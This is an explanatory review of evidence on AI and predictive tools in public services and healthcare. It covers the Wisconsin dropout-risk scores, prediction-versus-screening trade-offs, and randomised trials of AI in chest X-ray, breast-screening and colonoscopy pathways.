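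Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, studied about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade, the last year before high school. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and just under 70% of high-risk students. If you picked at random one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the first would have the better score about 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.80).

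The Markup, an American news outlet that investigates technology, described the same system as wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. Both descriptions can be right because the system was good at ranking students by risk but bad at predicting what would happen to any one of them. Most high-risk students graduated, but they were about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to.

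However, the order was unfair to some students. The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, especially for White students. In groups where 80% of students graduated on time, White students had scores of around 35 and non-White students around 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would have reached the White students earlier, although both groups had the same risk.

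Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design* to test whether the labels helped. This method compares people just above and just below a cut-off. The state added a margin of error, usually about 3 points, to each student's score, and labelled the student high risk if the total was under 78.5. A student with a total of 78.4 is practically the same as one with 78.6, but only the first has priority for help. If the priority is useful, students just below the cut-off should graduate more often than those just above it.

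Among the 1,888 students within a point of the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6. The interval includes zero, so the study did not detect a benefit, but it also did not rule out a large one. A rise of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

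The design also can't detect benefits to students far below the cut-off, who may have needed help most. And if counsellors used the scores and ignored the labels, they would have treated students just above and just below the cut-off alike, so the comparison would show no effect even if the scores were useful.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to turn a high-risk label into effective help. Two earlier randomised trials of similar warning systems found little beyond a small fall in chronic absence. The larger trial covered 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three states, and its schools struggled to implement the system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate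 by 7 percentage points. This trial shows that such a programme can work, but it tested the advice and the data together, so it cannot show how much the predictions contributed.

### Why a less accurate model might do as well

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models on the Wisconsin data. One used all of the data, and the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local incomes. Of the 11% of students whom the full model rated most at risk, 61% graduated on time. For the school-based model, the figure was 68%. The full model was better at finding students who would not graduate on time.

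The purpose of identifying students at risk of not graduating is to help them. Suppose tutoring raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the student is already almost certain to graduate. A state that tutors 1,000 students would then gain 50 graduates whether their chance of graduating was 61% or 68% to begin with, so the extra accuracy would not add any graduates.

The argument depends on help having about the same effect in both groups, which nobody has measured. Students chosen by the school-based model had better attendance and test scores, so Perdomo and colleagues think these students might respond better to help. But a struggling student in a good school might gain more from an hour with a counsellor than an average student in a poor one.

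About 10% of all students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the full model but were not in the school-based model's high-risk group. However, a state that targets whole schools can also offer smaller classes or better buildings, which it can't give to a single student. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result depends on how segregated Wisconsin's districts are and may not hold in a place like New York City.

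García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, describes the legal side of the same problem. American civil rights law allows public bodies to treat people differently by race only for a compelling purpose, and only as far as that purpose requires. Preventing dropouts could qualify, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union saw a potential violation if the labels stigmatised students without helping them. Some students had told The Markup that they found the labels stigmatising. The lawyer suggested using group data wherever they would serve the purpose, as they apparently would in Wisconsin.

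The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause while it looked for data tools that would meet schools' current needs. It did not say whether the system had worked. Perdomo and colleagues published their study at a conference in 2025 with the same main findings.

In 2024–25, 92% of Wisconsin's students graduated on time, the highest rate since the state began using the current measure in 2009–10, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI’s WISEdash Public Portal*. This doesn't show that the scores were useless, because students who finished on time in 2025 had started high school in 2021, when counsellors still had them. The first class to start without the scores will graduate in 2028, and even that class's graduation rate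 will reflect many other changes.

### Screening more people or predicting better

An agency that wants to reach more people in need can either improve its predictions or see more people. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, proposed comparing the two with a *prediction-access ratio*, the gain from seeing slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better.

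Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to programmes that look for the people in greatest need. They judge a model by the share of those people it finds with a limited number of places, a form of what researchers call allocation-aware evaluation. In their simplest model, where outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, that share is

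V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here α is the share of the population that the agency can screen, and β is the share counted as worst-off. R² is the proportion of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Φ⁻¹ turns each share into a cut-off on a bell curve, and Φ₂ is the probability that a person's predicted and actual outcomes both fall below their cut-offs.

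Suppose an agency has 1,000 clients and wants to find the 200 who are worst off. The formula gives these results:

| What the agency does | Worst-off people found |
|---|---|
| Screens 200 people at random | 40 |
| Screens 200 people, R² = 0.25 | 87 |
| Screens 200 people, R² = 0.35 | 98 |
| Screens 300 people, R² = 0.25 | 115 |

Starting from 87 people, the agency finds 11 more with a better model and 28 more with extra screening. Extra screening adds about 2.5 times as many people, so the agency should pay for it if it costs less than about 2.5 times as much as the better model.

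The ratio is meaningful only alongside those costs. Comparing 100 more appointments with a 0.1 increase in R² is otherwise arbitrary, and in some programmes no affordable data would produce that increase. A ratio above 1 supports more screening only if the two steps cost about the same.

For small steps of equal size, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio is at least 1 over a wide range of conditions, for example when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the worst-off make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and the agency can screen no more people than that group contains. When the agency can screen only a tiny fraction of those in need, the ratio becomes very large.

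One of two exceptions is an agency whose predictions are close to useless. If it screens 200 of its 1,000 clients at random, it would find 28 more of the worst-off by raising R² from 0 to 0.1, but only 20 more by screening another 100 people at random.

The other exception is an agency with nearly perfect predictions and just enough places for everyone in need. Its remaining mistakes involve people close to the cut-off, and small gains in R² then remove relatively large errors. At an R² of 0.99, the typical error is still a tenth of the typical spread in people's outcomes, and raising R² to 1 removes it. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe prediction as a "first and last-mile effort", but doubt that many real programmes reach the last mile.

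They tested the theory on German employment records, covering 274,515 jobseekers and about 554,000 periods of unemployment. They trained a model on periods that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long each person would be out of work. The model was then tested on periods that began in 2015 and reached an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of the periods lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

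An employment office would have found 56% of the cases of long-term unemployment by screening the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment. To find three-quarters, it would have had to screen about 40% of all jobseekers. When the office could screen no more people than were at risk, it gained more from screening another tenth of jobseekers than from raising R² by 0.1, as in the theory.

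Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also tried a decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper. With the tree, the share of high-risk people found fell by 1% to 8%, and an office could make up the loss by seeing more people. Caseworkers could understand the tree, which may matter more than a few points of accuracy. In an earlier pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a program that suggested the best employment scheme for each jobseeker.

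These calculations don't cover what happens after the screening appointment. They assume that screening someone who doesn't need help does no harm, and that the agency has something useful to offer those who do. Perdomo warns that the theory does not apply to invasive medical tests, which can injure people or lead to a wrong diagnosis. The theory would also work poorly for the hypothetical hospital with the fully booked CT scanner, where each extra person screened makes everyone else wait longer.

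### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

A model can also predict its target accurately when the target is the wrong one to use. An American algorithm used predicted health costs to decide which patients should get extra help with their care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients.

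Its scores were much less fair as a guide to illness. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Selecting patients so that both groups were equally ill at the cut-off would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The developer confirmed the problem in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The new version reduced this excess illness by 84% in the developer's data. The improvement came from changing what the model predicted, and a more accurate forecast of costs would not have achieved it. But the 84% figure is about who would be selected for extra help,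 and Obermeyer and colleagues did not test whether that help made anyone healthier.

Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong way to choose who gets help, because a programme with few places does the most good if it takes the people who will gain most, and they aren't always the most ill. In Perdomo's basic model the agency predicts each person's gain directly, but Perdomo notes that this is difficult and requires strong assumptions. An agency can check a prediction of illness against what happens to the patient, but it needs a comparison group to estimate the gain, because it can never see how the same patient would have done both with and without help.

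### Benchmarks for government work

The usual accuracy test for newer AI agents is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring method. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined more than 1,300 papers to see whether such tests would help a government office choose agents. They looked for realistic tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of handling a case do, and that either occur in government or have to meet similar rules. They also wanted each benchmark to report what the agent costs to run and how fairly it treats different groups.

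No benchmark met all of these criteria. About 21% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Just eight benchmarks tested connected steps of work relevant to the public sector, in fields such as court decisions, logistics and climate finance.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers and checked its results against their own reading of 54 of them. They argue that the model is unlikely to have missed a complete benchmark because it generally marked criteria as met more often than they did. This was true for realism and connected steps, but the model marked only 15% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 24% for the human readers. The review may therefore have missed some government benchmarks, though a paper that also met every other criterion would be unusual.

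A benchmark that met all these criteria would still be a local measure. It could show that an agent handles a realistic benefits claim correctly, cheaply and fairly, but not whether claimants get their money sooner once the agent works alongside real staff.

Testing accuracy is still worthwhile. Rystrøm and colleagues want better benchmarks rather than fewer, because a shared set of tasks lets people compare systems on equal terms and follow their progress. Bedi and colleagues ran 34 systems on the same 1,190 cases, which no hospital could do with living patients, and published their code so that others can repeat the test. When a developer releases a new model, a hospital can run it on the same cases within days, while a trial that follows patients may take longer than the model stays in use.

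Accuracy tests can also rule out a bad tool before anyone pays for such a trial. Liu and colleagues cite a widely used model from the software company Epic that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A hospital that found this in its own records could reject the model without first counting deaths.

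## Randomised trials of AI in cancer imaging pathways

Tests on old records can show how well a tool reads images, but not whether patients get a diagnosis sooner. A randomised trial can show this because chance decides who gets the tool, so if two large groups then fare differently, the tool is the likely reason. Two such trials of AI, in chest X-rays in England and breast screening in Sweden, measured both the step where radiologists used the AI and what happened to patients afterwards.

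### Chest X-rays in England

LungIMPACT, the trial in which AI moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, ran in five NHS trusts from July 2023 to December 2024. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors. A program called qXR checked each one for 29 kinds of abnormality.

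The trial switched prioritisation on or off at random each day. On days when it was on, the program put an alert beside suspicious X-rays in the radiologists' worklist so that they could report those first. On other days, X-rays stayed in their usual order. Whoever wrote the report could see the program's marks on all days, so the trial tested only the alert, not the use of AI as such.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
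|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

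The ratios compare geometric means, which are averages less affected by a few very long waits. A ratio of 0.85 means times were 15% shorter with prioritisation. Only the time to the report clearly changed. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 269 people from days with prioritisation and 289 from days without. Cancer stages were similar in the two groups.

The median time to a CT scan is longer than the time to diagnosis because many of the 13,347 scans were unrelated to the X-ray. People who have a chest X-ray often have a scan months later for another reason. When the researchers checked records by hand, they found that the X-ray had not prompted any of the scans done more than 14 days later, so the scans within 14 days are the better guide.

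About 3.4% of patients had a scan within 14 days when prioritisation was on, compared with 3.0% when it was off. This difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it was not one of the trial's main comparisons and may mean little. Comparing waiting times can't detect such an effect, because patients who never have a scan have no waiting time. If the effect is real, the alerts led to more scans but not to more cancer diagnoses.

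### A saving of half a day

The median reporting time fell by 12.9 hours, from 47.0 to 34.1. Without prioritisation, people with lung cancer typically waited 46 days, or 1,104 hours, for their diagnosis. If their wait had also fallen by 12.9 hours, it would have been about 1.2% shorter (12.9 / 1,104), and the ratio in the table would have been 0.99.

The actual ratio was 0.98, with a confidence interval that allows for a change of about a week in either direction. The trial therefore cannot show whether the half-day saving reached patients or was lost in the queue for a scan. Judging by the interval's width, reliably detecting a 1.2% reduction would take roughly 400 times as many cancer patients. Woznitza and colleagues designed the trial to detect a reduction of ten days.

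The 13-hour reduction may also be the wrong figure for these patients, because it covers all X-rays, more than 99% of which did not lead to a lung cancer diagnosis. The program marked something abnormal in 503 of the 558 people with lung cancer, so on days with prioritisation most of them should have moved up the queue, and their reports may have come more than 13 hours sooner. But if they would otherwise have waited the usual 47 hours, even an instant report would have saved them only two days, about 4% of the time to diagnosis.

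In a press release from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the study, Nick Woznitza said that the bottleneck was everything after reporting, including the CT appointment, the clinic slot and the specialists' meeting. About 44 of the 46 days come after the report, which supports his point. England's national guidance says that a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, and preferably on the same day. Only 477 scans in the whole trial took place within 72 hours, 241 with prioritisation and 236 without.

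### Same-day scans at a London hospital

Some of the same researchers had already shortened the time to diagnosis without AI in radioX, a trial at Homerton University Hospital in London (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*). In half of the sessions, chosen at random, a radiographer trained in reporting wrote the X-ray report before the patient left the department. If the X-ray looked suspicious, the hospital offered a CT scan that day. In the other sessions, radiographers aimed to report within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and 63 days without it (p = 0.03).

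Reporting itself was hardly any faster. The median report took less than an hour in the immediate sessions and about one hour in the others. Diagnosis still came 31 days earlier with immediate reporting, whereas in LungIMPACT reports were ready 13 hours sooner with no clear change in time to diagnosis. In radioX the patient was still in the building when the report was ready and could go straight to the scanner. Of the 49 people with lung cancer, 15 had a scan on the day of their X-ray.

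With only 49 cancers, the true gain could be much smaller than 31 days. The usual wait for a chest CT scan in England is about 15 days, so skipping that wait would explain only about half of the difference. Immediate reporting may have removed other delays, such as the time a family doctor takes to read a report and refer the patient, but some of the difference could also be due to chance. Patients who turned out not to have cancer did not leave the cancer pathway any sooner.

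The researchers also changed the main outcome from time to treatment to time to diagnosis, because the date of diagnosis was easier to define. That is a reasonable argument, but changing the outcome makes the result a little less convincing. In support of the result, a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, although from only 11 cancers.

LungIMPACT was meant to test whether AI could produce the same kind of change. ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the trial's entry in a public registry, told patients that on days with AI prioritisation they might have to wait for their result and, if possible, could have a CT scan the same day. Same-day scans were rare, with 88 on days with prioritisation and 84 on days without.

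Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they could have required hospitals to review every prioritised X-ray before the patient went home. They chose not to because that change to the pathway might have had an effect without any AI. They also say that nobody could have predicted the result with certainty, since radioX had worked in a similarly stretched service. However, a hospital that usually reports within two days cannot save ten days by reporting faster. A large gain was possible only if the scans also came sooner, and the trial left the timing of scans to each hospital.

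Other evaluations cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes. Woznitza and colleagues cite a Scottish service where the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced AI, at an extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray. Another hospital trust cut the time from X-ray to CT scan from 6 days to 3.6. Both had reorganised their services at the same time, and the Scottish one had added a radiologist and a staff member to guide patients through the pathway. These changes might explain the whole gain. A trial comparing AI alone, same-day scans alone, both and neither could separate the two effects.

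Such a trial might still show that AI is useful. In radioX a radiographer had to read every X-ray immediately, which a busy department may not be able to do. AI could pick out the patients who should wait while someone checks their X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues suggest a similar approach, in which an AI alert prompts an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a set of further tests.

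Meanwhile, the British government is expanding the use of AI for chest X-rays. In June 2026, three months after the LungIMPACT results, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026) announced £20 million to bring such tools to every trust in England by 2029. Its evidence is a local measure. Radiologists using the tools analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". As worded, this may compare all cases with only the most complex ones. The department also expects more patients to start treatment within 62 days of referral, but prioritisation did not bring treatment forward in LungIMPACT. The announcement describes the tools as a second pair of eyes for radiologists, a use that LungIMPACT did not test because radiologists had the AI's marks in both groups.

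### Cancers that the program marked and radiologists did not report

The program and the radiologists disagreed about at least one finding on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Specialists reviewed 26,505 of these, confirming 13,975 of the program's marks and rejecting 28,133, so about two marks in three were false alarms. Among marks for nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, more than four in five were false alarms. These rates would be lower if the count included the X-rays on which the program and the radiologist agreed. Staff said they could dismiss most of the false alarms quickly.

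The specialists found something that needed action on 4,994 (19%) of the X-rays they reviewed. The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which seems to include the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. Woznitza and colleagues have not yet worked out how many of these findings were missing from the original reports.

For 53 people with lung cancer, the program marked the X-ray as abnormal but the radiologist reported it as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when the program and the radiologist both marked the X-ray as abnormal. The 68-day difference is far larger than any time faster reporting could save, and the 53 people were nearly a tenth of all those with lung cancer.

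AI probably could not have brought all 53 diagnoses forward. "Abnormal" meant any abnormality, so the count would include a patient whose enlarged heart the program marked while missing the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases where the person writing the report had definitely made a mistake. Another 33 people had X-rays that both the program and the radiologist classed as normal, and their median time to diagnosis was 177 days.

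Sending every patient with a disputed X-ray for a CT scan would also be a poor solution. The specialists saw nothing that needed action on 21,511 of the disputed X-rays, and 57 lung cancers were later found in that group, about one for every 377 X-rays, compared with one for every 167 in the whole trial. The extra scans would mostly go to people at lower risk than average, and would lengthen the queue for a scanner that may already be the bottleneck. Woznitza and colleagues suggest combining the program's findings with each patient's underlying risk of lung cancer.

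Researchers in several countries have since used AI to look for missed cancers in a larger study of nearly 500,000 routine chest X-rays. Cipriano (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* that they identified 209 people with undiagnosed cancer in their lungs, or about one for every 2,400 X-rays. Any benefit to a health service would depend on how many CT scans it takes to find each cancer and how much later doctors would have found it anyway.

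### Breast screening in Sweden

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

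*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a program gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the scores and, for the higher-risk images, marks around suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back women in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them, so the trial depended on radiologists' willingness to overrule the program.

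| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The number of false alarms was almost the same. Additional cancers account for 76 of the 83 additional women called back, so the clinics that did the follow-up tests received little unnecessary work. The program therefore reduced demand on breast radiologists, who are in short supply in many countries, without overloading the next step. LungIMPACT's alerts, by contrast, only changed the order in which radiologists worked.

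The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

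This was a *non-inferiority trial*, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%. The confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 18%, so the AI method passed. The trial does not establish a reduction, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. Some reports claimed a reduction anyway. For example, ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which reproduces a press release from The Lancet, says that AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%.

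The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 compared with 89), fewer were large (38 compared with 48) and fewer were of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively, and the three categories overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

### Why interval cancers are a better measure than detection

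The detection rate rises whenever a tool finds another cancer, even one growing too slowly ever to make the woman ill. The interval cancer rate falls only if screening catches cancers that would otherwise have come to light soon afterwards. A trial that removes nearly half of the readings needs to measure this rate because it covers women who were told they were healthy, who are at risk if one radiologist misses something that a second would have seen.

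Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that interval cancers are typically more aggressive and that their frequency is a central measure of how well a screening test works. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, an outside radiologist, praises the trial's use of this measure in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) because it goes beyond the traditional counts of cancers found and women called back. Researchers can measure the frequency of interval cancers within a few years, while measuring deaths would take much longer.

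LungIMPACT's main outcomes were good system measures too, but time to diagnosis covers only people who were diagnosed. If a tool had caused doctors to miss some cancers altogether during the trial, the average would not have included the patients with those cancers.

### Overdiagnosis, deaths and cost

Gommers and colleagues also report that screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers (338 of 420), compared with 73.8% (262 of 355) without it. The totals include both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. Extra detections raise this percentage whether or not they help anyone. If screening with AI had found 100 more harmless tumours and nothing else had changed, the figure would have risen to 84% (438 of 520).

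Randomisation split the women into two groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had breast cancer. Yet doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, because screening found 76 more and there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the 65 may be cancers that standard reading would have found at a later screening. If so, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next rounds. Others may be overdiagnosed cancers, which would never have caused harm and were treated needlessly. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how many there are of each.

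Of the 76 additional cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue. When the trial's first results came out, the Italian researchers Nereo Segnan and Antonio Ponti said it was important to find out whether the extra in situ cancers were overdiagnosis, Springer Medicine reported. Hernström and colleagues later found that about half of the increase was in high-grade cases, which are likely to become invasive. There was no increase in the lowest grade, where overdiagnosis is the greatest concern. Nine of the extra cases were of intermediate grade and may or may not become invasive.

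The remaining 53 extra cancers were invasive. The largest increase was in grade I tumours (100 compared with 67), which tend to grow slowly, but AI-supported screening also found more of the dangerous triple-negative type (16 compared with 6). Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI support probably helps find cancers that matter. That seems likely for many of these women, although nobody can identify which ones.

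The trial has no results on deaths from breast cancer. Earlier treatment should prevent some, but the number depends on how many of the extra cancers would have become dangerous and how many of those would still have been curable at the next screening. The effect on costs is also unknown. Hernström and colleagues say it depends partly on the price of the software, and they are working on an economic analysis. Finding cancers earlier could reduce spending on treatment, while overdiagnosis would increase it.

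The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, so it may overstate the time saved. A mammogram with a high score and several marks may take longer to read than an ordinary one, and there were 65 more meetings at which two radiologists discussed a difficult case. If each of the 48,444 avoided readings would have taken one minute, the saving is about 800 hours. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that this time might shorten waits for other patients, but the trial did not measure how radiologists used it.

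### What trials of this kind leave open

MASAI tested risk scores, marks on the image and fewer second readings together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, or whether the same software would do as well in a different arrangement. Hernström and colleagues mention two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to human reading in other ways increased detection by only 4% to 5%. Countries where only one radiologist reads each mammogram could not reduce workload by cutting second readings.

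The way people use a tool may also change during a trial. In MASAI, cancer detection was 20% higher with AI after the first 80,000 women and 29% higher by the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it more. More trust could eventually become a problem if a radiologist reading alone stops looking closely at mammograms with low scores. Nearly all of the radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading mammograms without AI, so the trial provides little evidence about those who will train with it.

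Each trial tested one version of one product. LungIMPACT's software stayed the same throughout the trial, whereas a hospital that buys such a tool will receive updates. More accurate software probably wouldn't change LungIMPACT's main result, since the version tested already flagged 90% of the patients with cancer and they were still diagnosed no sooner. MASAI's result depends more on accuracy, because its software's score decides which mammograms get only one reading.

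Randomising by day also creates a problem in LungIMPACT. Patients in both groups used the same scanners and clinics, so a tool that lengthened the queue would have delayed both groups.

England started a much larger breast screening trial, EDITH, in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and assess whether AI can improve early detection, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that the tool will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. Its size means EDITH could measure a change in interval cancers much more precisely than MASAI did. But researchers will have to follow the women through later rounds of screening to find out how many of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed.

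## Polyp detection in colonoscopy and its long-term effects

As in breast screening, nobody yet knows how many deaths AI prevents by finding more growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. For colonoscopy, though, researchers have used a computer model to project outcomes ten years ahead.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a thin, flexible tube through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, usually a type called adenomas. Most adenomas never become cancer, but nobody can be sure which ones will, so endoscopists remove nearly all they find.

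*Computer-aided detection* software analyses the video during the procedure and marks anything that looks like a polyp. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one such program in four Taiwanese hospitals. The program sounds an alert and draws a blue box around the suspected polyp on a second screen. The endoscopist then decides whether the polyp is real and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it won't find a polyp hidden behind a fold if the endoscopist doesn't look there.

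### The adenoma detection rate

The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 endoscopists, whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients of endoscopists in the top fifth had a 48% lower risk of interval cancer (cancer diagnosed between one colonoscopy and the next) than patients of those in the bottom fifth. Each additional percentage point in the detection rate was associated with about a 3% lower risk.

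Better detection plausibly causes the lower risk, because more than half of the cancers that appear after a colonoscopy come from growths the endoscopist missed. The detection rate is available within weeks, while interval cancers take years to appear. The European society of endoscopists sets a minimum rate of 25%, while endoscopists in the United States now have a target of 35%, as Zhou notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025).

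However, the rate counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with five large ones. Its link with cancer also comes from comparing endoscopists with each other, and those with high rates probably look more slowly and carefully, so they also find more large or flat growths. Software that helps find only extra tiny adenomas would raise the rate without the other benefits of a careful examination. The same-day X-ray reports in the earlier example had the same flaw because they came without the phone calls.

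### More adenomas, most of them very small

Polyp-detection software helps endoscopists find more adenomas during colonoscopy. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) pooled 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 44.8% of colonoscopies with the software and 37.4% without it, according to Patient Care Online's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy*. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of adenomas missed fell from 35% to 16% in the six trials that measured it.

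Most of the extra adenomas are very small. In the Taiwanese trial of 1,356 participants, endoscopists found an average of 0.91 adenomas of 5 mm or less per colonoscopy with the software and 0.75 without it. The number of larger adenomas showed no clear difference.

The pooled trials are less clear about *advanced adenomas*, which are large or have other features that make cancer more likely. Endoscopists found an average of 0.13 per colonoscopy with the software and 0.12 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The American College of Physicians' summary, *AI-assisted colonoscopy does not improve detection of advanced neoplasias* (2024), bases its headline on a comparison of this kind. But the share of patients with at least one advanced growth of any type rose from 11.5% to 12.7%, a rise unlikely to be due to chance. Finding an advanced growth in one more patient per hundred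 would matter much more than finding more tiny adenomas.

Endoscopists in nearly all of these trials knew when the software was on, which may have made them look harder. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study that avoided this problem by giving the software to a second observer while the endoscopist worked without it. The extra polyps the observer found raised the detection rate by only 1.1 percentage points and changed the date of the next colonoscopy for 2.3% of patients.

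Results from everyday practice have also been weaker. Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, describes a three-month trial in Stanford's unit. The detection rate was 40.1% with the software and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

### Ten years in a computer model

None of the 44 trials measured how many people later developed or died of bowel cancer. Hassan, Repici and colleagues (2025) estimated this in *BMJ Medicine* using a *microsimulation*, which creates many imaginary people and uses probabilities from real studies to determine what happens to each of them. They simulated four groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69. Two groups had a colonoscopy as their first screening test, and two had one because a stool test had found blood. In each pair, one group was examined with the software and the other without it.

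The calculation starts with the rise in the adenoma detection rate from the trials. An observational study of real endoscopists then supplies the risk of cancer at each detection rate, so a higher rate gives the imaginary patients a lower risk. Survival figures for each stage of cancer turn cancers into deaths, and guidelines on follow-up turn adenomas into further colonoscopies. The model assumes that everyone attends every appointment. Bretthauer and colleagues give its results per 10,000 people over ten years:

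| | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
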